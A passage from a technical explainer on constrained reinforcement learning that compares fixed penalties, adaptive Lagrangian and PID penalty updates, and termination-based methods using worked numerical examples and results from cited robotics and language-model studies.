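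Random exploration probably explains much of this caution. The policy varies its actions during training, so a robot at the edge of the lane will sometimes drift over the line. Driving at 1.8 metres instead of 1.3 gains the robot about 15 points per step at the widest part of the path, under the reward formula that Yun and colleagues used. If the penalty were 1,000 points for each step outside the lane, and random variation carried the robot over the line on 2% of steps, the penalty would average 20 points per step. That is more than the 15-point gain, so the robot would score higher by staying further from the line.

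The same formula shows why a low penalty fails. At the widest part of the path, a robot at the edge of the lane loses 7.6 points per step compared with one that stays on the path. A penalty of less than 7.6 points per step can't keep the robot in the lane there. The robots trained with the low penalty went up to 8 metres outside the lane.

Low penalties also made the outcome unpredictable. For the drone that had to stay below a ceiling, the ten training runs with the low penalty varied so much that the 95% confidence interval for the typical share of safe episodes ran from 7% to 90%. With the high penalty, the interval ran from 99.9% to 100%. A designer who tests a borderline penalty in a single run may therefore wrongly conclude that it is large enough.

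Very large penalties also make returns harder to estimate. In the identity-check example, with a penalty of 4,000, twice the minimum, skipping the check loses an average of 2 points per call. But 999 calls in 1,000 gain 2 points, and the remaining one loses 3,998. The standard deviation is about 126 points, so the learner needs about 4,000 calls before the average loss equals its standard error. A larger penalty helps only up to a point, because exposures still occur only once per 1,000 skipped checks and the penalty can't affect learning until one occurs.

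A large penalty also distorts the learner's other estimates. Training programs usually fit value estimates by minimizing squared errors, so an error of 2,000 points counts a million times as much as an error of 2. A few violations can then dominate the fit, and the learner can fail to distinguish good answers from mediocre ones. This is consistent with what Thomas and colleagues found when they raised $C$ by hand. The robots had substantially fewer violations but took longer to earn reward. In the figure-of-eight drone study, the larger penalty even led to more violations during training.

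A single penalty also can't produce a small, permitted rate of violations. Suppose a late answer gains the telephone agent 0.4 points on average and the company allows 1% of answers to be late. The optimal agent is always late if the penalty for lateness is below 0.4 and never late if it is above. At exactly 0.4, an optimal agent may be late on any share of calls from none to all. Massiani and colleagues prove the same point with a two-state example and conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to limits that allow some risk. Real calls differ in how much an extra second helps, which makes the change from always late to never late more gradual, but finding the penalty that yields 1% still takes trial and error. Training can automate that search by raising and lowering the penalty as the measured violation rate changes.

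### When training divides by the spread

In group-relative training, which is common for language models, the program may divide scores by the group's standard deviation. A large penalty then increases the standard deviation and so shrinks every other score difference in the group.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task. Three succeed and earn 1, four fail and earn 0, and one violates a limit and earns $-C$. The table shows the resulting advantages.

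| Penalty $C$ | Success | Failure | Violation | Gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.13 | −0.38 | −1.89 | 1.51 |
| 3 | +0.82 | 0 | −2.45 | 0.82 |
| 10 | +0.54 | +0.25 | −2.62 | 0.29 |
| 100 | +0.40 | +0.37 | −2.65 | 0.03 |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 makes the violation's score only 40% worse, because with eight attempts no score can fall below $-\sqrt{7}$, or about −2.65. But it cuts the gap between success and failure by a factor of 50. Failures get a positive score once the penalty exceeds 3, and at 100 the model gets almost as much encouragement for a wrong answer as for a right one. In this group, a penalty of 1 already gives the violation by far the worst score, and a larger penalty mostly does harm.

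A heavy penalty harms task learning only in groups that contain a violation. If one attempt in eight crosses the limit, about two thirds of groups contain a violation. If one in a hundred does, only 8% of groups are affected, and most groups train the model normally. The penalty therefore does the most harm early in training, when violations are frequent.

Rare violations cause the opposite problem, because the penalty may be too weak at any size. In the identity-check example, skipping the check earns the agent 2 extra points and exposes an account once in 1,000 calls. Suppose the program scores 64 attempts at a time and the agent skips the check in half of them. In about 97% of groups, no account is exposed. Every attempt that skips the check then scores +1 and every careful attempt scores −1, so the 32 attempts that skip it push the policy toward skipping with a total score of +32. In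 the other 3% of groups, the attempt that exposes an account scores about −7.9 and the other 31 that skip the check score slightly above zero, for a total of about −4. A larger penalty can't bring that total much lower, so these rare groups don't offset the +32 from the others. The $g/p$ rule gives a penalty of 2,000 points, but under this scoring even a billion would not be enough.

Removing the divisor makes the rule hold again. The violating attempt then gets a score near −2,000 instead of −7.9, and the average over many groups is correct. But the updates become very uneven, and capping the size of each update will weaken the penalty again.

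The program can also score task reward and violations separately, then add the two scores with a weight on the violation score. In the group of eight, a success then scores about 2.1 more than a harmless failure, whatever the weight. In the identity-check example, the weight would have to exceed about 250 to deter the shortcut. Penalizing the skipped check itself is still much easier, because half the attempts in each group then violate the rule and any penalty above 2 points reverses the scores.

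## Penalties that rise with the violation rate

Instead of guessing which penalty yields a violation rate of 1%, designers can specify the rate and have the training program search for the penalty. The usual way to do this is the Lagrangian method, in which the size of the adjusted penalty is the Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$. Each round of training has three steps:

- The program runs a batch of episodes and measures how often they cross the limit.
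- It subtracts $\lambda$ from the reward for each violation and updates the policy.
- It raises $\lambda$ if the measured rate was above the allowed rate, and lowers it if the measured rate was below.

The last step follows this formula:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\text{measured rate} - \text{allowed rate})\big)$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the penalty changes. The penalty never falls below zero, because a negative penalty would reward violations. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes $\lambda$ as a "learned price" of violating the limit.

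The formula comes from a contest over a single quantity, which the policy tries to make large and the multiplier tries to make small:

$$\text{average reward} - \lambda\,(\text{measured rate} - \text{allowed rate})$$

When the measured rate is too high, raising $\lambda$ makes this quantity smaller. For any one policy, the quantity is linear in $\lambda$, so the value of $\lambda$ that minimizes it is zero if the policy is within the limit and the largest allowed value if it isn't. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls this response "bang-bang" and proposes a curved version of the objective that avoids it. The ordinary method avoids jumping between these extremes by changing $\lambda$ in small steps.

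The telephone agent from the previous section gains 0.4 points on average from a late answer. The company allows 1% of answers to be late, the agent starts at 6%, and $\eta$ is 5, so the penalty rises by 5 × (0.06 − 0.01) = 0.25 points a round. The table assumes that the agent starts to change only after an update with a penalty above 0.4.

| Round | Measured rate | Change in penalty | Penalty after the round |
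|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 6% | +0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 6% | +0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4% | +0.15 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 2% | +0.05 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 1% | 0 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0% | −0.05 | 0.90 |

When the rate gets back to 1%, the penalty is more than twice what a late answer gains. The agent then becomes too cautious and probably skips lookups it has time for. The penalty falls slowly, by at most 0.05 a round, because the measured rate can't go below zero. If the agent stays at 0%, the penalty doesn't drop below 0.4 until round 18. Late answers then become worthwhile again, and the cycle can restart.

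If the allowed violation rate is zero, every violation raises the penalty permanently. Designers who use this method to enforce a "never" limit therefore end up with a large fixed penalty and all its drawbacks.

### Overshoot and how to damp it

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains the overshoot with control theory. The standard update adds up all past excesses, which engineers call integral control. The penalty rises as long as the violation rate is above the limit, so it peaks when the rate returns to the limit and no longer needs to fall.

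A simplified model shows why this produces a cycle. Let $x$ be the measured rate minus the allowed rate, and let $\lambda^*$ be the penalty at which violations stop paying. Suppose the rate falls faster the further the penalty is above $\lambda^*$:

$$\dot{x} = -k(\lambda - \lambda^*), \qquad \dot{\lambda} = \eta x$$

Here a dot means the rate of change over training, and $k$ measures how quickly the policy responds. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives $\ddot{x} = -k\eta x$, the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring, which oscillates forever. Real training usually has some friction. In the general equation that Stooke and colleagues use, the friction depends on the curvature of the reward and the cost with respect to the policy.

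Their remedy is PID control, a standard technique in engineering. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, and the penalty becomes a sum of three parts:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,x + K_I \textstyle\sum x + K_D\,(\text{rise in the rate})\big)$$

The proportional part depends only on the current excess, so it acts at once and disappears when the rate is back at the limit. It acts as friction in the spring model. The integral part is the old update, with its sum held at zero or above. The derivative part raises the penalty whenever the rate has gone up since the last round, even if the rate is still within the limit.

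Suppose the company adds a proportional part with $K_P = 5$ and the agent responds as before. The penalty is 0.50 after the first round instead of 0.25, so the rate starts to fall one round sooner. When the rate reaches 1%, the penalty is 0.70 instead of 0.95.

Stooke and colleagues tested this in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move toward goals and incur a cost for touching hazards. With the standard update, costs oscillated or overshot in most of the tasks. Letting the multiplier change faster removed the oscillations, but the penalty then swung between extremes and the robots earned less reward. Adding the proportional part reduced violations over a wide range of step sizes while keeping rewards high. The derivative part removed the remaining overshoot in the example they show, a four-legged robot pressing buttons.

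The right step size also depends on the scale of the rewards. If the telephone agent gained 4 points from a late answer instead of 0.4, a penalty rising by 0.25 a round would need 16 rounds to match that gain. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the violation signal to match the reward signal. In one task, this made learning nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

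Researchers have continued to look for steadier controllers. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses one that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. It includes the standard and PID updates as special cases, but was tested only in simulation. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that Lagrangian methods are very sensitive to their settings, and return to a fixed weight. They apply it to the amount by which the average cost exceeds its limit, and add a small bonus for staying within the limit. According to their theorem, the weight is large enough if it at least equals the multiplier at the optimum, so a designer could estimate a suitable weight from a Lagrangian run.

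### When no policy can meet the limit

Suppose database failures make 3% of answers late whatever the agent does. With an allowed rate of 1%, the penalty rises by 5 × 0.02 = 0.10 points every round and never stops. After 1,000 rounds it is 100 points.

A penalty that large leaves little weight on the task reward. Stooke and colleagues divide the combined training signal by $1+\lambda$ because a large multiplier can otherwise change the policy too much in a single update. With $\lambda = 100$, the task reward has a weight of 1/101, so the agent learns almost nothing about how to answer correctly.

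The steady climb is also a useful warning. A penalty levels off once it is large enough to make the policy comply. If it keeps climbing at a constant speed, violations are continuing however large it gets, and the speed divided by $\eta$ gives the amount by which the violation rate exceeds the limit. Here that is 0.10 ÷ 5 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. The limit may be unattainable, the detector may be flagging compliant answers, or the policy may not have found the compliant behaviour yet. The program can't determine which of these is the cause, so people have to decide what to change. Many programs cap $\lambda$, which protects the task reward but hides the climb, so developers then need to watch for a penalty that sits at its cap while the violation rate stays too high.

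### Violations along the way

The main objection to this method is that it can't learn without violations. If each round in the first table is 1,000 live calls, 250 callers get a late answer in the first seven rounds, but the limit allows only 70. Stooke and colleagues point out that the convergence proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, which means many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

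The method also controls only the average violation rate, which can hide violations on particular tasks or in particular episodes. If the rate oscillates during training, the average can also hide periods when the policy exceeds the limit. A policy that alternates between 2% and 0% meets a 1% limit over the whole run, but the company deploys the policy from a single point in training, when its rate may be 2%.

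Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, compared an adjusted (Lagrangian) penalty with a run-time assurance filter. The simulated systems had to stay balanced and earned extra reward for waiting longer between control updates. Before each action, a simple model predicted the tilt at the next update. If the predicted tilt exceeded a threshold, the filter substituted a backup controller's action and the shortest waiting time. The Lagrangian version used the same prediction but only subtracted a penalty, with an allowed violation rate of 1%.

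The table gives the share of time steps on which the actual tilt exceeded the threshold, averaged over three training runs. Haroon and colleagues call exceeding the threshold a hard violation. The quadrotor here is a simplified drone that moves in a vertical plane.

| System | Adjusted penalty, best checkpoint | Adjusted penalty, final model | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 7.95% | 43.49% | 0% |
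| CartPole | 0% | 0.26% | 0% |
| Quadrotor | 35.40% | 59.35% | 0% |

The penalized policies were also less efficient. At their best checkpoints, they waited 21–52% less between updates than the filtered policies. Haroon and colleagues suggest that the filter let the policy choose long waits, whereas the penalty made it more cautious.

In the quadrotor figures, a violation means exceeding 9.6 degrees, the angle that triggers the filter. An episode ended only at 30 degrees, so a rate of 35.4% doesn't mean that the drone crashed a third of the time. But the Lagrangian version was trained against the same 9.6-degree threshold and failed to stay within it.

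Haroon and colleagues' proof does not fully support their claim that the filter's zero violations hold "by construction". It shows that the backup controller reduces a combined measure of the drone's deviations in a linear model, and they acknowledge that a single quantity such as tilt can still grow briefly. The filter also masked a decline in the underlying policy. On the quadrotor, it flagged about 2% of steps at the best checkpoint and 12% in the final model.

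That decline suggests that the learning algorithm, DQN, caused some of the trouble. On a more detailed drone model, the researchers used SAC, an algorithm that rewards the policy for keeping some randomness. The Lagrangian version then had no hard violations and waited slightly longer than the filtered one, although this was a single training run. The DQN comparison also used the standard update without PID control, and the researchers chose the checkpoint with the highest reward per step, which may not be the safest.

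The comparison shows that a Lagrangian penalty can miss its target badly and that longer training can make the miss worse, but it doesn't establish how often this happens. The adjusted penalties that Yun and colleagues tested also fell well short, so the result was not due to chance. A filter is the better choice where designers have a good model of the system and a working backup controller. Haroon and colleagues had both because their systems only had to stay near a known balance point.

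### Where some violations are tolerable

Some limits are budgets, and exceeding them now and then does little harm. The length of a language model's answers is a good example, because a few long answers cost money and time but nothing else. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, trained small mathematics models to stay within an average budget of tokens, the word fragments that a model writes. The multiplier rises when the average length of a batch is over the budget and falls when it is under. For a budget of $B$ tokens, an answer of length $L$ earns

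$$\text{reward} - \lambda \max\left(\frac{L-B}{B},\, 0\right)$$

Answers within the budget receive no penalty. Liu and colleagues also tried a version without the maximum, which gave the model extra reward for every token it saved, even far below the budget. The model's answers soon became extremely short and its accuracy collapsed. The multiplier still uses the plain average, without the maximum, because otherwise it could never fall.

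They also cap the multiplier $\lambda$ so that a right answer always scores higher than a wrong one. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the longest right answer earns $1 - \lambda$ and a short wrong answer earns 0, so $\lambda$ has to stay below 1. This makes the budget a soft limit by design, since the model gains by exceeding it if that is the only way to get the answer right.

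With this budget, the average answer on four mathematics tests shrank from 5,176 tokens to 2,462, while accuracy fell slightly, from 51.1% to 50.3%. A rival method with a fixed length penalty averaged 3,277 tokens and 47.2% accuracy. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the adjusted penalty may not explain the whole gap.

The test average was still above the training budget. Answers averaged 1,556 tokens on one test and 3,976 on the hardest, AIME 2024. Liu and colleagues want the model to use more tokens on hard questions, which an average budget permits.

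Designers can also put the limit on performance instead of length. In *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025), the program shortens the length budget while the model stays above a minimum level of performance. This suits a company that knows how much accuracy it needs but not how many tokens that takes.

The method is also useful when a task has many requirements and nobody knows how to weight them. In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) taught a robot with six wheeled, telescopic legs to stand up without a task reward. They wrote the whole task as limits on the robot's final pose, its tilt, the speed of its hip joints, falls, and contact between its body and the floor. Each limit had its own multiplier, which started at zero and served as its weight. The robot learned to stand in simulation, and the policy worked on the real machine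 without further training. Robots trained with five hand-written reward functions all failed to reach the target pose, though the researchers don't claim that every reward function would fail.

This robot made its mistakes in simulation. The telephone company could likewise use the method for late answers, training on simulated calls and checking the final rate before deployment. The method would be a bad way to prevent exposed accounts, because an allowed rate above zero permits some exposures and a rate of zero turns the method back into a large fixed penalty.

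## What ending an episode teaches

When a training program ends an episode at a violation, nobody has to choose a penalty, because the policy loses all the reward it would still have earned. If the episode continues after step $t$, the learner credits the action with $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$, the reward for that step plus the discounted estimate of what follows. If the episode ends, the learner credits only $r_t$. Termination therefore acts as a hidden penalty of

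$$\gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

The size of this penalty depends on how much reward the agent could still have earned. Suppose the telephone agent handles conversations of ten problems each, earns 1 point per solved problem and solves 90% of them. The program ends the conversation after any late reply. If the agent replies late to the first problem, it loses the other nine, worth 8.1 points on average. If it replies late to the ninth, it loses about 0.9 points, and if it replies late to the tenth, it loses nothing. If the agent could solve every problem by taking longer, it would score best by answering the first nine on time and the last one late, so every conversation would contain a violation. An agent that doesn't know how many problems remain can't time its late replies this way.

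The hidden penalty also depends on how good the policy is, and it is often smallest when violations are most likely. Termination doesn't deter an untrained agent that solves no problems, because the agent has no future reward to lose. It also doesn't deter a robot that is already falling and can't recover.

### When the policy gains by ending the episode

If the expected future return is negative, termination becomes a reward. Suppose an agent loses 0.1 points per step, has 30 steps left, and wins a final reward of 1 with probability $p$. Without discounting, continuing is worth

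$$p - 30 \times 0.1 = p - 3$$

Crossing the limit ends the episode, and ending it is worth 0 points. Even an agent that is certain to succeed expects −2 points from continuing, so training makes it more likely to cross the limit. The sooner it crosses, the more negative reward it avoids.

One remedy is to subtract a penalty $C$ when the episode ends at a violation. Continuing is then better if $p - 3 > -C$, so $C$ has to exceed $3 - p$. Policies rarely succeed early in training, so designers should assume that $p$ is 0 and set the penalty above 3. They should also allow for the longest possible episode. With 100 steps left, the penalty has to exceed 10. If the violation itself earns $g$ extra points, they have to increase the penalty by $g$.

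The other remedy is to make all rewards non-negative, so that the agent can never gain by ending an episode. Wagener and colleagues relied on this condition to prove that any penalty above zero can suffice. In the example, adding 0.1 to every step's reward makes continuing worth $p$. But an added constant can change the task when the policy controls how long an episode lasts. With 0.1 added, the agent no longer loses anything by being slow, and with 0.2 added, it earns 0.1 points for every step it delays. A discount factor below 1 can restore some of the incentive to finish quickly without negative rewards.

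### Time limits and true endings

Training programs also stop episodes for reasons unrelated to the policy's behaviour. A program might stop an episode after ten seconds so that a walking robot can practise from a new starting position. This is called truncation, and the learner should still estimate the rewards that would have followed.

Suppose the robot earns 1 point per step and could walk indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.99, its future reward is worth 100 points. If the program treats the time limit as a true ending, it credits the last step with 1 point instead of 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. The advantage is then −99, as if the robot's last action had made it fall over. If the program includes the estimated future reward, the advantage is 0. The error also distorts the value estimates, because the robot's situation may look the same after two seconds as after ten, while the recorded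 returns differ greatly.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two cases. If the time limit exists only to make training convenient, the program should add the estimated value of the final situation. If the task really ends at that time, the policy needs the remaining time as an input.

The opposite mistake is to treat a violation as truncation. The learner then adds the reward that would have followed, so the policy loses no reward for crossing the limit. A program that records both events with a single "done" flag will make one mistake or the other. Whether to reset the simulator is a separate decision, so a program can stop counting reward after a violation but let the robot keep moving.

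### Ending at the first violation

Sun and colleagues turn a constrained problem into an ordinary one, which they call an early-terminated decision process, by ending the reward at the first violation. If the lowest reward for continuing is high enough, which designers can ensure by adding a constant, the optimal policy stays within the limits wherever possible.

The method gives the learner little help in returning to safety. Once a robot has crossed a limit, it collects no reward whether it recovers or makes matters worse. If it breaks some limit on its first step in every episode, it never collects any reward. This is likely early in training when a task has dozens of limits.

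### Termination by degrees

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, proposed a milder method called Constraints as Terminations. It gives each violation a probability of ending the reward, and larger violations get a higher probability. If $\delta_t$ is the termination probability at step $t$, the policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(\prod_{k=0}^{t}(1-\delta_k)\right) r_t\right]$$

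The product is the probability that the reward has not been cut off at any step up to and including $t$. If the robot stays within its limits, every $\delta$ is zero and the formula gives the ordinary return. A step with $\delta = 0.1$ multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by 0.9. Ten such steps in a row reduce all later rewards to about 35% of their value.

The program doesn't have to draw random numbers or stop the simulation. It multiplies each reward by $1-\delta$ and replaces the usual end-of-episode flag, which is 0 or 1, with $\delta$. (One sentence of the paper has the program multiply rewards by $\delta$, but the paper's algorithm and objective use $1-\delta$.) The learner then credits an action with

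$$(1-\delta_t)\big(r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})\big)$$

This version also reduces the reward for the violating step, which partly closes the loophole at the end of an episode. In the ten-problem conversation, a late final answer with $\delta = 0.25$ is worth 0.75 points, while an on-time one is worth 0.9. But with $\delta = 0.05$, the late answer is worth 0.95, so the agent still gains by being late.

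#### Setting the probability

The termination probability comes from the limit with the most serious violation:

$$\delta = \max_i \; p_i^{\max}\,\text{clip}\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\,0,\,1\right)$$

Here $c_i^+$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$, or zero if it is within the limit. The scale $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent violations of that limit. The clip keeps the ratio between 0 and 1, and the cap $p_i^{\max}$ is the highest termination probability that a violation of that limit can cause.

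Suppose a robot may apply at most 3 newton-metres of torque to a joint, and it applies 4. If the scale is 5 and the cap is 0.25, then $\delta = 0.25 \times 1/5 = 0.05$. Halving the excess also halves $\delta$, so the learner gets credit for moving back toward the limit even while it is still over it.

After each batch of training data, the program updates the scale:

$$c_i^{\max} \leftarrow \tau\, c_i^{\max} + (1-\tau)\max_{\text{batch}} c_i^+$$

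The decay rate $\tau$ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how slowly the scale changes. As the robot improves, its worst violations shrink, and so does the scale. If the scale in the torque example falls from 5 to 1, the same excess of 1 newton-metre ends the episode with probability 0.25 instead of 0.05. The scale also makes violations in torque, speed and force comparable, so designers don't have to choose a weight for each.

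Because the formula takes the maximum, several simultaneous violations make termination no more likely than the worst of them would alone. Designers can therefore add limits without making termination overwhelmingly likely. However, a robot already far over one limit can also exceed others to a lesser degree without increasing the chance of termination.

#### Soft and hard caps

Chane-Sane and colleagues set the cap to 1 for limits the robot should never break, such as a ban on hitting the ground with its body or knees. For other limits, they raised the cap from 0.05 to 0.25 over training, so the robot could explore first and face stricter enforcement later.

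With a cap of 0.25, the reward lost to a violation depends on the future return. Suppose the current and future reward total 60 points. A violation with $\delta = 0.25$ benefits the agent only if it increases that total by more than 20 points, because 0.75 × 80 = 60. A small violation with $\delta = 0.01$ benefits the agent if it adds more than about 0.6 points. Soft limits like this therefore leave some small violations even after perfect training.

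Even a cap of 1 doesn't make a limit hard in the sense used earlier. Under the formula, a violation a tenth as large as the scale ends the episode with a probability of only 0.1. When termination is certain, it removes only present and future reward, so a route that collects enough reward before the violation can still be worth taking, as it can under a finite penalty.

### The original robot experiment

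The 2024 experiments used Solo-12, a light four-legged robot that has to keep its joint torques below 3 newton-metres. The researchers set more than 60 limits, some to protect the robot and some to make its gait look natural. They trained the robot in simulation to follow speed commands on flat ground. The table gives averages over four training runs. Its last column shows the share of time in which at least one joint exceeded the torque limit.

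| Method | Task reward | Time over torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints as Terminations | 682.9 | 0.5% |
| Penalties in the training objective | 593.2 | 8% |
| Certain termination at any violation | 0 | not applicable |
| Cap of 1 for every limit | 0 | not applicable |

The last two versions never learned to walk. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that the certain-termination version failed because the robot always broke some limit at the start and so received no useful feedback. They built that version themselves to resemble Sun and colleagues' method, so its failure doesn't prove that the original method would fail on this task. They also reproduced the penalty method themselves.

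The researchers then moved policies from simulation to the real robot and tested them on stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as the robot's body, with 160 attempts for each kind of policy. With an ordinary reward for following speed commands, the robot succeeded in 79.4% of attempts and spent 0.5% of the time over the torque limit. When the researchers expressed the speed commands as limits too, success rose to 90.6%, but the time over the torque limit rose to 1.7%. Most of the gain came from climbing stairs sideways, which the robot often didn't attempt when trained with the ordinary reward.

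The limits on gait normally applied only on flat ground. When the researchers kept them on everywhere, the success rate fell to 34.4%, because the robot has to tilt its body to climb. The robot also exceeded the torque limit more often, 3.7% of the time. The maximum in the formula may have contributed, because a robot that is already breaking a posture limit may get no extra penalty for using too much torque.

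### Negative rewards under partial termination

Chane-Sane and colleagues assumed non-negative rewards, but engineers often add penalties for power use or jerky movement. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, explain why this is a problem. If a step earns a task reward $r^+$ and a power penalty $\lambda\psi$, where $\psi$ is the power used and $\lambda$ is here the weight on it, partial termination changes the total to

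$$(1-\delta)r^+ - (1-\delta)\lambda\psi$$

The penalty shrinks along with the task reward. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for its task and loses 3 for using too much power, for a total of −2. If it also breaks a torque limit and $\delta$ is 0.5, the total for that step rises to −1, so the robot scores better by breaking the limit. High torque tends to increase both power use and $\delta$, so the two often rise together.

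The paper overstates how often this makes a violation worthwhile. Termination also scales down future reward, so if the robot above is expected to earn another 50 points, the violation reduces its total from 48 to 24. A violation increases the total only when the current and future reward together are negative, as in the $p-3$ example. This is most likely early in training or in a task where penalties outweigh rewards.

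The researchers solve this by rewarding low power use instead of penalizing high power use. Their robot earns a bonus proportional to $\exp(-\psi/\mu)$, where $\mu$ sets how fast the bonus shrinks. For the legs, $\mu$ is 450 watts, so the robot gets the whole bonus at zero power and 37% of it at 450 watts. Since every reward is now non-negative, a larger $\delta$ can never raise the return. At $\delta = 1$ the bonus disappears too, so the robot still has no reason to save power during a severe violation. The support for this design is algebraic, as the researchers did not train a version with penalties for comparison.

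They tested their design on a simulated four-legged robot that walks under lunar gravity and moves an arm to a target. In 5,000 ten-second episodes on easy terrain, the robot never fell, hit anything with a part other than its feet, or exceeded the limit on foot impacts. These three limits had a cap of 1. The robot exceeded the knee-torque limit 0.006% of the time, compared with 13.92% for a robot trained without the soft limits.

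The robot also broke its speed limit of 0.25 metres per second 11.58% of the time. The farthest targets were 2.5 metres away, so to reach one within ten seconds the robot had to travel at the limit the whole way. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues regard this as the intended behaviour of a soft limit that conflicts with the task. Designers who want fewer violations could allow more time or bring the targets closer.

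### One scale for different phases

The running scale causes problems when a task has phases with very different violations. Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues found this in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where they trained a simulated spacecraft to catch a tumbling piece of debris. The spacecraft has to fly up to the debris, press an arm against each of two opposite sides, and stop it from rotating.

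While the arms press on the object, the spacecraft's body should drift at no more than 0.01 metres per second. During the approach, it travels at about 0.1. If the tight limit applies throughout, the approach exceeds it by 0.09 in every batch, and the scale settles near that value. A drift that exceeds the limit by 0.01 during capture then has a termination probability of only

$$0.25 \times \frac{0.01}{0.09} \approx 0.03$$

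The researchers replaced this limit with two. A loose limit of 0.08 metres per second always applies, and the tight limit applies only during contact. Each has its own scale, so violations during the approach can't affect the scale for capture. The same excess drift now ends the episode with a probability of about 0.5. The separate scale accounts for a ninefold increase in that probability, and the researchers also doubled the cap from 0.25 to 0.5.

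With the split limits, the spacecraft succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 trials. In a comparison version, a single limit switched from loose to tight at contact but used one scale throughout, and the success rate fell to 23.8%. That spacecraft still reached and gripped the object in every trial but usually failed to bring it to rest. The researchers attribute the drop to the shared scale, but that may not explain all of it, because the comparison version used the loose limit during the approach. A speed of 0.1 would exceed that limit by only 0.02, so the approach should have inflated the scale much less than in the calculation above.

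The researchers also applied their limit on the debris's rotation only during contact. The spacecraft can't affect the rotation before contact, so a limit that was always active would reduce its reward from the first step, whatever the spacecraft did.

The same problem could arise in the telephone company. If account investigations sometimes overrun their limit by 50 seconds and share a scale with billing questions, a billing answer that is one second late would end the episode with probability 0.25 × 1/50 = 0.005. If billing questions instead have their own scale, with a worst overrun of two seconds, the probability is 0.25 × 1/2 = 0.125.

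Rare extreme violations can also weaken enforcement for a while. At the satellite researchers' decay rate of 0.95, one violation a hundred times the usual maximum raises the scale almost sixfold, and the excess takes about 14 batches to halve. Developers should therefore monitor the scales as well as the violation rates.

### Survival and budgets

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) shows that training with partial termination can solve the problem of maximizing reward while keeping the probability of survival above a chosen level. The paper describes partial termination with a continuation probability $\alpha$, which equals $1-\delta$. It defines survival using an imagined inspection at a random step, which has a probability of $1-\gamma$ of happening at each step. The policy survives if no termination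 has occurred by the time of the inspection.

Their result also clarifies what happens when designers add a constant $\kappa$ to every reward. With returns rescaled by $1-\gamma$, the change to the objective is exactly

$$\kappa \times \text{probability of survival}$$

The constant therefore acts as a penalty for termination. If task rewards lie between 0 and 1 and designers add 10 to each, each percentage point of survival probability is worth 0.1, a tenth of the largest possible average task reward. Designers who add a constant only to avoid negative rewards may make the policy far more cautious than they intended. Designers can also adjust the constant during training to reach a target survival probability, much as the Lagrangian method adjusts a penalty.

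Designers also have to choose what termination stops in algorithms that reward randomness or restrict how far the policy can move from a reference. It can stop these terms along with the task reward, or stop only the task reward. Milosevic and colleagues built a version of each. In the first, dropping a constant from the randomness term can change which policy is best, although dropping it is harmless in ordinary training.

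They tested the second version on simulated humans with up to 90 muscles. The reward at each step was 1 minus the effort, and the constant 1 already favoured survival. Exceeding limits on walking speed, ground force, joint torque or muscle use reduced the continuation probability. The resulting gaits matched human measurements about as well as those from a specialized method that keeps changing its reward weights. On the 90-muscle model, the new method reached its best match after 21 million steps, compared with 90 million for the specialized one. Each result comes from three training runs.

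Partial termination is less suitable for a budget on total violations. Suppose 90% of episodes contain no violations, the rest contain 50 each, and every violation multiplies the continuation probability by 0.82. The average survival probability at the end of an episode is then almost exactly 90%. If the bad episodes contain 500 violations instead, that average is still about 90%, but the average number of violations rises from 5 to 50. After the first few dozen violations in an episode, almost no reward remains to be lost, so further violations barely reduce the return.

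Experiments on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks with limits on total cost, reflect this difference. The survival methods greatly reduced violations compared with unconstrained training, but they did not meet the cost limit on every task. On a task in which a simulated car presses buttons among hazards, one of them either exceeded the limit or lost most of its reward, depending on its settings. An adjusted penalty is a more natural choice for a limit on total cost because it penalizes every violation.

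### When a person ends the episode

So far, the designers have known the rule for termination. A passenger who takes over from a self-driving car may follow no written rule. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model an observer whose reasons the learner doesn't know. Each action adds a hidden cost to a running total, and the probability that the observer ends the episode rises with that total:

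$$P(\text{end at step } t) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(b - \sum_{k\le t} c_k\big)}$$

Here $c_k$ is the hidden cost of step $k$, and $b$ is the observer's tolerance. Suppose $b$ is 5 and each hard braking adds 1 to the total cost. The probability of a takeover at a given step is 0.7% before any hard braking, 12% after three and 50% after five. If the passenger takes over after the fifth, the first four also contributed. A learner that attributes the takeover only to the last action will wrongly infer what the passenger objects to.

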